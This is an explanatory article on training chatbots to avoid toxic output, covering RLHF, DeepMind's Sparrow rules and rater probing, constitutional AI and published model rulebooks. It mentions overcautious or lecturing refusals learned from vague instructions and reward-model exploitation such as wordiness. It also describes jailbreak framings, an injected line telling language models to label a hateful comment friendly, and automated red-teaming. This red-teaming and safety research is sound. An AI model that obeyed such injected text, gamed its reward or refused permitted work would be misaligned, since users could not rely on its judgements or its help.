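# Training chatbots to avoid toxic output: reinforcement learning from human feedback and rule-based variants such as Sparrow

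## What toxic output is and how human feedback is used against it

Toxic output is text from a chatbot that insults, threatens, harasses, demeans or stereotypes people. It is one kind of harmful output, which also includes dangerous advice. Developers reduce both largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge samples of the chatbot's replies, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score well with that model. In some variants people judge the replies against written rules, and in others a language model applies the rules instead.

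### Why language models produce insults

A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers fit these probabilities to a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and the program writes by drawing one token after another. The fitting aims only at accurate prediction, whether or not the text is polite. Where web pages tend to continue a sentence with a slur, an accurate model gives the slur a high probability and sometimes writes it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call this objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

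The text used to train language models contains a lot of toxic material. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, were toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive forums. At least 40,000 of the documents were linked from a forum that Reddit had quarantined, and about 4,000 from a white-nationalist forum that it had banned.

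A list of forbidden words can't reliably identify toxic output. It would miss "People like you shouldn't be allowed to have children", which contains no rude word, and it would block words that a nurse, a novelist or someone reporting abuse may need. Whether a remark demeans anyone depends on who makes it, to whom, and what came before, and people who see all of that still disagree. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), at least three people labelled each of several hundred machine-written passages, and their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. So there is no formula for toxicity that the training process could use. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) starts from this problem, noting that for many deployed systems "there is no program that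 computes the system's objective".

### Scoring toxicity by machine

Researchers still needed to check hundreds of thousands of texts for toxicity. Most used Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 to help moderate comment sections. Perspective is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, and it returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models.

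The best known of those evaluations is RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman's team took 100,000 sentences from English web text, drawing equally from four bands of Perspective score, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. A model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the prompt failed if at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. Across the five models tested, 82% to 90% of toxic prompts failed. Harmless prompts failed about half the time, with rates of 48% for GPT-2 and 50% for the far larger GPT-3.

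"At least once in 25 tries" is a demanding standard, and the figure is easy to misread. A 50% failure rate over 25 tries can mean an average risk of under 3% on any single try. The figure shows that an innocent opening can easily lead to toxic text, but it is a poor guide to how often one user would see it.

Gehman and colleagues also linked the behaviour to the training text by continuing GPT-2's training on toxic documents in one run and non-toxic documents in another. The share of harmless openings that led to something toxic rose from 48% to 77% after the toxic run and fell from 48% to 23% after the non-toxic run.

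The reliability of these numbers depends on Perspective, which scored each text without considering the speaker, target or earlier conversation. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change, and Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring the same RealToxicityPrompts prompts later cut the number labeled "toxic" by 49%. Old and new results on the test are therefore not comparable unless someone rescores both with the same version. That will soon be impossible, since Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the service's last day as December 31, 2026.

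Researchers also disagree about what a Perspective score means. Gehman and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues both read it as a probability, so that 0.9 would mean a 90% chance that the text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments in which half were toxic. When toxicity is rarer than that, a larger share of high scores are false alarms. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in the half-toxic set, the same evidence would mean a chance of about 16% in a collection where only 2% of texts are toxic. Scores can still rank models sensibly, and Welbl's team found that average Perspective scores and average human ratings rose and fell together across the models they compared.

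### What developers tried before RLHF

Early methods changed the training data or the choice of words. Data filtering removes documents with high toxicity scores and trains a new model on the rest. Steering shifts the model's word choice as it writes. The simplest version sets the probability of every word on a blocklist to zero. The plug-and-play language model (PPLM), a more elaborate version, uses a small toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity at each step. Output filtering samples several continuations and keeps one that a classifier scores as clean. The table gives the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries.

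| Method | Source | Harmless openings, before → after | Toxic openings, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of words | Gehman and colleagues | 48% → 43% | 88% → 81% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | Gehman and colleagues | 48% → 23% | 88% → 59% |
| PPLM steering | Welbl and colleagues | 44% → 25% | 87% → 76% |
| Strictest data filtering | Welbl and colleagues | 44% → 17% | 87% → 41% |
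| Output filtering, up to four samples | Welbl and colleagues | 44% → 5% | 87% → 31% |
| Strictest data filtering plus output filtering | Welbl and colleagues | 44% → 1% | 87% → 8% |

The result in the last row still leaves problems. The strictest data filter removed 78% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary text about as poorly as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Welbl and colleagues also asked people to read the continuations that still scored above 0.75. After strong detoxification, most of these were not toxic, as one would expect once real toxicity has become rare. Lowering the score further might have made no difference that a reader would notice. It would also have worsened a harm that *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) had documented, which is that these methods made models worse at handling minority dialects.

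All the methods in the table except the blocklist used a classifier built for comment sections to define what counts as toxic. They were also applied to continuations of web text, whereas a chatbot has to answer people, including those who are rude to it or ask it for an insult.

### RLHF in three steps

RLHF takes its standard of good behaviour from people who judge what the system does. Christiano, Leike and colleagues designed it for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it or write it down as a formula (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). Toxicity fits that description well. Bai, Jones and colleagues expect human feedback to help most where people's intuitions are complex and easy to elicit but hard to formalise (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

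In an invented exchange, a user writes that a flatmate never washes up and asks what to say to him. The chatbot produces two candidate replies. Reply A suggests calling him a filthy pig who was raised in a barn. Reply B suggests telling him that the dirty dishes are a nuisance and proposing to take turns.

Developers first collect many thousands of human judgements. In this case, a paid rater reads the user's message with both replies and picks B, without having to define an insult or say how bad A is. For InstructGPT, an early chatbot-like system, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who ranked replies to some 33,000 prompts. The contractors had also written example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the starting model first learned to imitate those answers.

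Next the developer trains a reward model, a second model that reads a conversation with a reply and returns a single number. Training adjusts the model until the replies that raters preferred tend to get higher numbers. Suppose it gives B a score of 1.5 and A a score of −0.5. Under the usual formula, this two-point gap means a rater is predicted to choose B about 88% of the time. The reward model is useful because it can also score replies that no rater has seen. If a different user complains about a colleague and the chatbot suggests calling her a lazy cow, the score should be low, because the reply resembles A in the way that mattered to raters.

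The third step trains the chatbot itself, which researchers call the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever selects actions. Here the policy is a probability distribution over possible replies. It receives the message about the flatmate and writes a new reply, which the reward model scores. A learning algorithm then makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more probable and those of low-scoring replies less probable. Over many thousands of rounds with different messages, replies like A become rare. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the policy from producing only one reply that always scores well.

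No rater reads the replies in this last step, which makes RLHF affordable but also vulnerable to errors in the reward model. The policy is trained to raise the reward model's scores, which only estimate what raters would choose. If the civil reply in most of the training pairs was also the longer one, the reward model may give higher scores for length as well as civility, and the chatbot will become wordy.

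### Sparrow, and the line from 2017 to now

Sparrow is a research chatbot that DeepMind presented in September 2022. It answers questions, searches the web for evidence, and runs on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Its raters did two jobs. In the first, they chose the best of several replies, as in the example above. In the second, called adversarial probing, each rater received one rule, such as a ban on threatening statements, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether it had. Glaese and colleagues fitted one kind of reward model to the choices and another to the verdicts on rules, and trained Sparrow on both. Google had earlier collected labels for individual rules for its LaMDA chatbot, but did not use the separate labels to reduce violations. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes Sparrow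 as "a research model and proof of concept", and the company never deployed it. Sparrow is useful for understanding the method because the researchers described each stage in detail.

The method began in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, where 5,000 human comparisons were enough to make a model continue passages in a more cheerful or more descriptive style.

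Three chatbots followed in 2022: OpenAI's InstructGPT in March, Anthropic's assistant in April and Sparrow in September. InstructGPT's raters mainly rewarded useful answers, and its toxic output fell modestly without any training aimed specifically at harm. For Anthropic's assistant, Bai and colleagues collected a separate dataset on harm. They asked raters to provoke the model into toxic language or help with wrongdoing and, at each turn, to mark the more harmful of two replies. The raters decided for themselves what counted as harmful, whereas Sparrow's raters answered more specific questions.

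In December 2022 *Constitutional AI* (2022) moved part of the judging from people to a language model. Anthropic explains that the model first criticises and revises its own replies using written principles, and is then trained by reinforcement learning on AI feedback. Anthropic now uses both human and machine judgement. In January 2026 it wrote that Claude models use the company's new constitution, a long document that explains how Claude should behave and why, to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as the work of paid raters.

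### Ordinary users and determined ones

The person with the untidy flatmate is an ordinary user, who wants help and would be unpleasantly surprised by reply A. A determined user wants reply A, or something much worse, and will keep rewording the request until the chatbot produces it. The request might be presented as a line in a play, a translation exercise, or the opening of a story for the chatbot to finish. Researchers call such an input a jailbreak when it makes a trained model produce output that its training was meant to prevent.

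For ordinary users, the natural measure is the share of replies that are toxic across typical conversations. If a user is determined to get a toxic reply, it matters more whether any attempt works, because trying many times takes little effort. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 63%.

Before training, Sparrow's starting model was guided only by a written example of good dialogue, and it rarely produced harmful language unless users tried to provoke it. Glaese and colleagues therefore could not rely on everyday use to collect failures and asked raters to cause them. In Sparrow's best-known result, raters trying to make the trained model break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Ordinary users should have seen violations less often, while someone with more skill and patience than a paid rater could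 expect to cause them more often.

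## Writing the rules the chatbot must follow

DeepMind needed a set of rules before its raters could try to make Sparrow break them. A single broad rule such as "do no harm" is short, applies to every conversation, and comes close to what most people would say they want from a chatbot. But two people applying it will often disagree about whether something like a joke about lawyers does harm. A list of narrow rules makes each decision easier but can't cover everything.

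### Sparrow's 23 rules

Glaese and colleagues chose the list. The table groups its 23 rules by subject.

| Subject | Rules | What they forbid or require |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 2 | No harmful generalisations about groups; no microaggressions (subtle expressions of bias against marginalised groups) |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | No threats, sexual aggression, attacks on someone's identity, insults, or other hateful or harassing language |
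| Posing as human | 4 | No claims to a body, to feelings or opinions, or to a human life history; no building a relationship with the user |
| Misinformation | 7 | No obvious falsehoods, guesses about the user, claims of real-world actions, conspiracy theories, or medical, legal or financial advice |
| Helpfulness | 4 | Make sense, stay on topic, address the question, avoid repetition |
| General harm | 1 | Nothing that could be considered harmful |

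The rules are short, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not build a relationship to the user". A few include an exception. For example, Sparrow must not offer financial advice, but it may answer general questions about investment. The researchers kept the rules short because a rater got a different one for each conversation and had to understand it without reading the other 22.

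Only the seven rules on stereotypes, hate and harassment deal with toxic output. Four others forbid Sparrow to pose as human, and three forbid it to act as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. The raters' 8% success rate against Sparrow covers attacks on 18 of the rules (all except the general one and the four on helpfulness), and 11 of those 18 have nothing to do with insults or stereotypes. The 8% therefore averages quite different failures and does not measure toxicity.

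The researchers wrote the helpfulness rules after watching the starting model fail. Harmful replies were too rare for that approach, so they began the harm rules from the literature and looked for examples afterwards. They drew on a taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, another of harmful language online, and published definitions of microaggressions. They preferred these finer categories to "toxicity", a term earlier researchers had found ambiguous. An in-house legal expert helped with the rules on medical, legal and financial advice, and the conspiracy rule follows Wikipedia's article on the subject. One of the taxonomies includes doxing, the publication of someone's private details, but they left it out because they could not see how to turn it into a rule.

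Glaese and colleagues chose the rules to test their method and wrote that the list would need a lot of expansion before real use. Some of the rules seem to have had unwanted effects. For example, when a user asked what the lines on your palm mean, Sparrow replied that it was not human and had no body.

### Narrow rules and the people who apply them

The researchers also tested whether such detailed rules were worthwhile. They collected 1,078 conversations with the starting model. In 538 of them, the rater tried to make the model break one specific rule. In the other 540, the rater tried to make it break the general harm rule, and the instructions listed the specific rules as examples. New raters then judged the conversations, with two independently checking each one against every rule.

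Raters who aimed at a specific rule got the model to break that rule more often than raters who aimed at harm in general. The difference was especially clear for rules like the ban on financial advice, which people seldom think of when asked to make a chatbot do harm, even with the rule on a list in front of them. A developer who needs more examples of a particular failure can therefore ask raters to try to cause it.

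Specific rules also brought the raters' verdicts closer together. Glaese and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares actual disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The expected figure is how often two verdicts would differ if someone shuffled all the verdicts at random among the conversations. If raters call a fifth of the conversations harmful, shuffled verdicts would differ about 32% of the time. In that case, an alpha of 0.53 would mean that raters disagree about 15% of the time, and an alpha of 0.37 about 20%.

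When people judged whether a conversation broke the general harm rule, alpha was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.46. For the specific rules, the researchers merged the verdicts into a single answer on whether the conversation broke any of them, and alpha was 0.53, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.59. The specific rules brought a real but modest gain in agreement, and people still disagreed a lot.

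The benefit of narrow rules may be even smaller for toxicity, because Sparrow's harm rules include those on posing as human, and it is easier to tell whether a chatbot claimed to have a body than whether a remark demeans someone. In Glaese and colleagues' rule-by-rule results, agreement was low on microaggressions and middling on the general harm rule. A narrow rule seems to help most when raters can observe a violation rather than having to judge whether one occurred, and the rule against microaggressions, though narrow, still requires that judgement.

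Even the people who wrote the rules could disagree about them. A user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, ideally someone kind and caring like Sparrow, and Sparrow answered that it was clearly not a male. One researcher thought the reply assumed that the user was a woman, but another pointed out that it did not. A third objected that Sparrow had not made clear that it has no gender. They concluded that Sparrow had followed the rule in question but might have broken a different one.

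The general rule helped the researchers find gaps in the specific rules. From the conversations in which raters had attacked the general rule, they picked out 36 whose ratings suggested a gap, and one of the team confirmed that 19 contained a harm no specific rule covered. That makes at least 19 of the 566 conversations, or about 3%, though Glaese and colleagues give the total as 540 elsewhere. Five of the 19 contained advice on killing or poisoning people, and three contained advice on suicide. In another, the chatbot invented a husband's recent Google searches for a user who suspected an affair.

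The list includes very little toxic output, only one case of racial slander and one remark that "some people look funny". The rule on identity attacks seems to have already forbidden the slander, so the raters may have missed it. These raters found few gaps in the seven rules on toxicity, but the rules had large gaps on dangerous advice.

Developers can fill such gaps with more rules, but a person can keep only a few in mind. Glaese and colleagues asked each person to apply at most five to a conversation.

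### The case for a broad principle

A language model that judges replies in place of a human rater doesn't get tired, and it may need less detailed rules. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested this by reducing the written rules to one idea, that a chatbot should do what is best for humanity, which they phrased in nine ways. One version reads: "Which of these responses indicates a preference for avoiding any harm to humanity?" For each of 97,706 questions, a language model picked the better of two replies using one of the nine phrasings, drawn at random. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train a chatbot.

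The researchers aimed the questions at traits such as a stated desire for power or survival, not at insults or crime. Even so, the largest reward model, with 175 billion parameters, recognised ordinary harmful replies better than one trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harm. Crowdworkers then compared chatbots and found that one trained on the broad principle and human judgements of helpfulness was almost as harmless as one trained on a constitution that targeted harmful replies directly.

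The principle worked less well where its connection to human welfare was unclear. The reward model scored a reply that didn't insist on an AI's right to its own identity higher than one that did only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Smaller reward models did fairly well on ordinary harm but failed on most of the subtler traits. Kundu and colleagues concluded that detailed principles still give finer control over particular harms.

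The two experiments used different judges, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Sparrow's. Many people applied Sparrow's general rule, each with their own idea of harm, and their verdicts varied. Kundu's team gave its principle to a single model, which could apply roughly the same idea of harm every time. That idea came from the model's training text, and nobody had written it down. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that a model may fill in a vague principle with the views best represented in its training data, and that this is hard to notice before release. Kundu and colleagues also acknowledge that a very short constitution "offloads important normative questions to an opaque AI model".

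People fill gaps in their instructions in the same way. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes raters at OpenAI who ranked replies to users talking about self-harm. Some raters favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no help to someone in another country. More precise instructions could have prevented this. Mu's team also noticed that language models, like Sparrow's raters, did better with narrow questions. The models judged whether a reply contained an apology more accurately than how well it met a whole policy.

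OpenAI, which publishes a rulebook called the Model Spec, argues for detailed rules in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It accepts that there is some truth in the objection that a capable model could work out the right behaviour from "be helpful and safe". But it replies that people disagree about values, and a more intelligent model cannot calculate which trade-off is correct. If the instruction is that short, the model alone decides what to refuse, and the public has no text to dispute. OpenAI also rejects the principle that Kundu's team tested, at least as an instruction to a model. It writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously.

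Anthropic puts more weight on judgement. In its constitution of January 2026, it generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement in Claude, and it explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants so that Claude can handle cases the rules don't cover. It acknowledges that fixed rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, and it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as on helping with biological weapons. In practice the two companies are closer than their arguments suggest, because OpenAI also limits its unbreakable rules to a relatively small set and doesn't expect explicit rules to capture everything that matters.

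Long lists can also contain overlapping rules. *C3AI* (2025) starts with 58 of Anthropic's constitutional principles and uses a statistical method to select 15 for training a model. Four of those 15 are still about cultural sensitivity.

### What counts as unsafe, and how to respond

A rule like "no insults" specifies what a chatbot should avoid, but not what it should do when a user asks for an insult. Mu and colleagues separate the two into a content policy, which defines which requests count as unsafe and sorts them into categories, and a behaviour policy, which assigns a kind of response to each category. Sparrow's rules are nearly all about content, though the ones on medical and legal advice include an instruction to suggest a doctor or a lawyer instead.

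In Mu's experiments, the content policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy had three responses. In a hard refusal, the chatbot apologises briefly and says it can't help. A soft refusal is more tailored. For example, if a user asks for methods of self-harm, the chatbot acknowledges their distress but withholds the methods. The third response is to comply.

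An invented example shows how the two policies work together. A volunteer moderates a football club's online forum, where someone has posted a comment in Spanish calling an ethnic group vermin and demanding that its members be thrown out of the stadium. The volunteer pastes the comment into a chatbot and asks whether it is hate speech and what it means in English.

The message is full of hateful language, and a chatbot trained only to avoid such language might refuse. A good content policy prevents this by taking into account what the user wants. The volunteer wants an assessment and a translation of existing text, not new abuse. Mu and colleagues use almost the same case, a request to classify harmful text, to illustrate the boundary of a content area, where the behaviour policy may require the chatbot to comply. So the chatbot should explain that the comment dehumanises people because of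 their ethnicity, and translate it faithfully, because a softened translation would mislead the moderator.

Small changes to the request lead to other answers. The table gives one reasonable way to fill in the two policies.

| The user asks the chatbot to | Content policy | Behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the comment is hate speech | Analysis of a hateful text | Comply |
| Translate it | Conversion of a text the user supplied | Comply |
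| Write three more like it | New hateful text | Hard refusal |
| Write something just as vile about the poster's own ethnic group, because the poster has been tormenting the user | New hateful text, requested in distress | Soft refusal, with an offer to draft a firm reply or a complaint |
| Reword it so that the forum's filter lets it through | Both conversion of a supplied text and help in spreading hate | Depends on which category the developer ranks higher |

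The last row shows why developers keep revising these documents. Each category looks clear until a request fits two of them.

The behaviour policy should also cover tone. Mu and colleagues warn that if the people judging responses lack precise instructions, the model can learn to be overcautious or to lecture people. Their rules therefore mark down any refusal that criticises the user for asking.

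### Hateful content in the published rulebooks

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) would allow the translation for the football moderator. The version of October 27, 2025 sorts disallowed content into prohibited, restricted and sensitive material. The only prohibited material is sexual content involving minors, which the chatbot must not translate or summarise even when the user supplies it. For all other disallowed content, including hateful text, OpenAI makes an exception for transforming what the user has provided.

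The exception does not cover writing new insults in Spanish. OpenAI treats disallowed content the same whether it is written plainly, enciphered, written backwards or translated into another language. Its rules also cover the case where the commenter adds a line telling any language model to label the forum comment as friendly. Text inside quotation marks has no authority by default, so the chatbot should treat that line as part of what it is assessing. OpenAI's example is a spam comment that tells language models it is definitely not spam.

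OpenAI has separate rules against hateful content directed at protected groups and against abuse, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the commentator thezvi. The abuse rule has low authority, and OpenAI explains that the model should generally comply when a user asks it to "roast" them. Consent is a plausible reason for the difference, since a user can agree to jokes at their own expense but can't agree on behalf of an ethnic group whose members are not in the conversation.

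OpenAI openly accepts that users could abuse these permissions. For example, a user could pose as a moderator, get a fluent translation of a hateful comment, and post it. OpenAI discusses a similar case, in which someone who claims to be a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods but could be a thief. The model should answer, because otherwise it would have to withhold any knowledge that someone might abuse. OpenAI handles any later misuse through its usage policies and, if necessary, action against the account.

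OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record updates to the Model Spec since that version, in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own abilities. The notes list no change to the treatment of hateful content.

Anthropic's constitution has no comparable set of content categories. None of its absolute prohibitions concerns insults or slurs, so Claude has to judge requests for hateful text case by case, considering who is likely to be asking and what harm could follow. However, a business that builds a product on Claude cannot instruct it to demean the product's users in ways they would not want.

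Both documents describe how a company intends its models to behave. OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, which it usually aims to keep zero to three months ahead of their present behaviour.

### Who should write the rules

Sparrow's researchers wrote its rules with advice from legal and subject experts. Glaese and colleagues were uneasy about this. They pointed out that their method would enforce harmful rules as readily as good ones, so it matters who controls the rules and whether the people affected can see them and have a say. OpenAI's process for writing its Model Spec is broad for a company, but everyone involved works there. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and representatives of many departments approve the final version.

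*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) discusses Anthropic's earlier constitution under the heading "Private Constitutional AI". It credits the approach with putting values into a document people can read, whereas ordinary RLHF leaves them implicit in thousands of ratings. However, being able to read the rules does not give people a say in writing them.

In 2023, Anthropic tested public input into a chatbot's rules in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, it asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The principles that won broad support overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. A model trained on them did about as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics, and showed less social bias on a standard test.

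OpenAI asked people to react to rules it had already written. In February 2025 it described pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which it said did not yet reflect broad perspectives. In August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of over 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with the Model Spec, and said the company had changed the text in response to some of the disagreements. The changes went into the September 2025 version. This is weaker evidence of public authorship than Anthropic's trial, since people may accept a rule they would never have proposed, and OpenAI decided which objections to adopt.

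Samples of this size are a particular problem for rules on toxicity. Glaese and colleagues note that harm from chatbots falls most heavily on underrepresented groups. A group making up 1% of the population would have about ten members in a representative sample of 1,000, and the other 990 could outvote them on whether a joke about the group is harmless.

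## Collecting human judgements of good and bad replies

To train Sparrow to follow its rules, DeepMind needed people to apply them to Sparrow's replies. The company recruited raters on a crowdsourcing website and mainly asked them to pick the best of several replies and to try to make Sparrow break a rule. Whenever training produced a better version, raters tested it too, and DeepMind used their judgements in the next round of training.

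### Picking the best reply

In the first job, the rater opens an unfinished conversation, such as one that ends with a user asking whether a tomato is a fruit. The rater first says whether the chatbot should search the internet before answering. The screen then shows several candidate replies, usually four, two of which quote a web page as evidence. The rater marks whether each reply is plausible and whether the quoted evidence supports it. For replies without evidence, the rater marks whether facts from the web could support them. After marking the replies, the rater chooses the best one, which is added to the conversation before the next turn. A model also writes the user's lines, and the rater picks the best of those in the same way.

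Raters could also mark every reply as bad. This matters for toxicity because a forced choice between two insults would look like approval of the milder one.

Glaese and colleagues trained on 73,273 of these comparisons, including 23,412 reused from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answered single questions with quotations from the web.

The comparisons were a weak source of information about the rules. Many raters had never tried to get Sparrow to break a rule or judged whether a conversation broke one, and the researchers suspect that some unknowingly preferred replies that broke the rules. For example, a rater might well like the reply "I love that song too", although Sparrow's rules forbid it to claim to have feelings.

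### Trying to break one rule

In the second job, adversarial probing, each rater gets one rule and learns from the instructions that Sparrow sometimes breaks it. The rater chooses a topic where that might happen, then has a reasonable conversation while trying to steer Sparrow into breaking the rule. For example, a rater given the rule against insults might complain about an untidy flatmate and ask what to call him.

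Afterwards the same rater judges whether Sparrow definitely broke the rule, probably broke it, probably followed it or definitely followed it, or marks "unsure". Glaese and colleagues discarded the unsure verdicts and merged the other four into "break" and "follow". They collected 14,576 probing conversations and had each one rated against one or more rules.

Choosing the best of four replies doesn't show whether any of them is acceptable, since all four may be acceptable or all four offensive. Raters therefore also gave a verdict on whether the chatbot had broken a rule. But the person giving the verdict had just been trying to make Sparrow break that rule, and may have been too ready to report success. As a partial check, other raters read finished conversations in a separate task and judged them against a rule.

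Probing saves a great deal of reading because violations are rare in ordinary conversation. Raters recorded about 79 violations of the rule against insults. If one ordinary conversation in a thousand contained an insult, someone would have to read about 79,000 conversations to find as many. The experiment with 1,078 conversations showed that naming a specific rule raised the yield of violations further.

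### Fewer ratings for the worst language

The raters' effort was spread very unevenly across the rules. The table compares the rule against claiming feelings with the seven rules on toxic output. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Rule | Ratings | Share judged a violation | Violations, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claims to feelings or opinions | 4,302 | 41% | 1,764 |
| No insults | 562 | 14% | 79 |
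| No identity attacks | 547 | 15% | 82 |
| No stereotypes | 546 | 14% | 76 |
| No hate or harassment | 539 | 14% | 75 |
| No threats | 517 | 9% | 47 |
| No microaggressions | 515 | 10% | 52 |
| No sexual aggression | 284 | 13% | 37 |

All seven toxicity rules together received 3,510 ratings, about 13% of the total and fewer than the single rule about feelings. The gap in actual violations is wider still, with about 450 examples of toxic output against nearly 1,800 claims to feelings. The researchers also set aside 30% of the conversations for testing, which would leave roughly 55 insults to learn from. (The percentages pool many versions of the model, so they don't show how often any one version broke a rule.)

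Much of this gap was deliberate. To protect raters, Glaese and colleagues set strict limits on how many examples of each harm they would collect and how often one person could see certain harms. They raised a limit only if raters reported no effect on their well-being. They also started work on the rules covering more harmful content later in the project. They think the shortage of data is one reason the final Sparrow model remained vulnerable on insults, stereotypes and microaggressions. Protecting raters conflicts with training the model under this method, because the model needs examples of abuse to learn to avoid it, and somebody has to provoke or read each one.

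### What the work does to raters

Raters could skip any task or rule without losing pay. After each task involving harmful language, they answered a survey about how it had affected their well-being compared with similar tasks without such language. Raters reported a more negative effect in 12 of 533 surveys on probing (2.3%). Of the 209 raters who judged finished conversations, 13 reported a more negative effect (6.2%).

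The difference may have arisen because a prober could turn down a rule before the conversation began, whereas someone judging a finished conversation had to read it before deciding whether to skip it. Two raters mentioned skipping a conversation about sexual content because it made them uncomfortable. Another concern came from a rater who felt bad about the negative things they had written while probing and wanted the researchers to know they didn't believe them. The researchers then changed the instructions to say that they understood this.

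These figures are much lower than in Welbl and colleagues' study, where 62.3% of annotators said that labelling toxic text affected them more negatively than similar work. Glaese and colleagues were surprised by the difference. They suggest that mixing harmful and harmless rules and letting people skip helped, but they didn't test this. Part of the gap may come from different ways of counting. Welbl's team surveyed the same people repeatedly and used each person's worst answer, while the 2.3% is a share of surveys. Someone who reported a worse effect in just one of ten surveys would count fully towards the 62.3%, but only one of their ten surveys would count towards the 2.3%.

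People who probe for abuse of their own group may be affected more. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean regional universities, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the prestigious universities in Seoul. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT express that prejudice. Their distress and negative feelings rose by about one standard deviation, and afterwards they thought others saw their group less favourably. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants whose reactions worried them. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and some found it empowering to protect their own community.

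The experiment had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of probing from the effect of thinking about discrimination for 45 minutes. The researchers also excluded applicants with signs of trauma, so an unscreened group might have fared worse. Even so, a survey that asks mostly unaffected people about their well-being could easily miss this kind of harm.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that probing carries its own risks because the prober has to play a malicious person and helps produce the harmful text. The evidence is better for content moderators, who decide what to remove from online platforms. In two samples, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, found probable post-traumatic stress disorder in about 26% of moderators and probable depression in 42% to 49%. These figures are a poor estimate of the risk to chatbot raters, because moderators see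 graphic images and video as well as text, and because data labellers, whose work is closer to rating chatbot replies, were part of the healthier comparison group.

They may still help guide prevention. Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators who had a lower opinion of their workplace culture were more depressed, and they conclude that the amount of disturbing material alone does not determine the risk. That is a reason to take working conditions as seriously as limits on exposure. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports, for instance, that Anthropic gave the riskier job of reviewing finished attacks only to workers it knew better.

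### Questions written by a machine

A language model can do some of the probing. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested this on an earlier DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They gave a second copy of the underlying language model the start of a numbered list, headed "List of questions to ask someone", and it continued the list with questions. The chatbot answered each question, and a classifier labelled the answer as offensive or not. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) led to offensive replies.

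They then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for provoking offensive replies. Its success rate rose to over 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A stronger penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour made its questions more varied but less successful, roughly matching those of paid human attackers on both measures.

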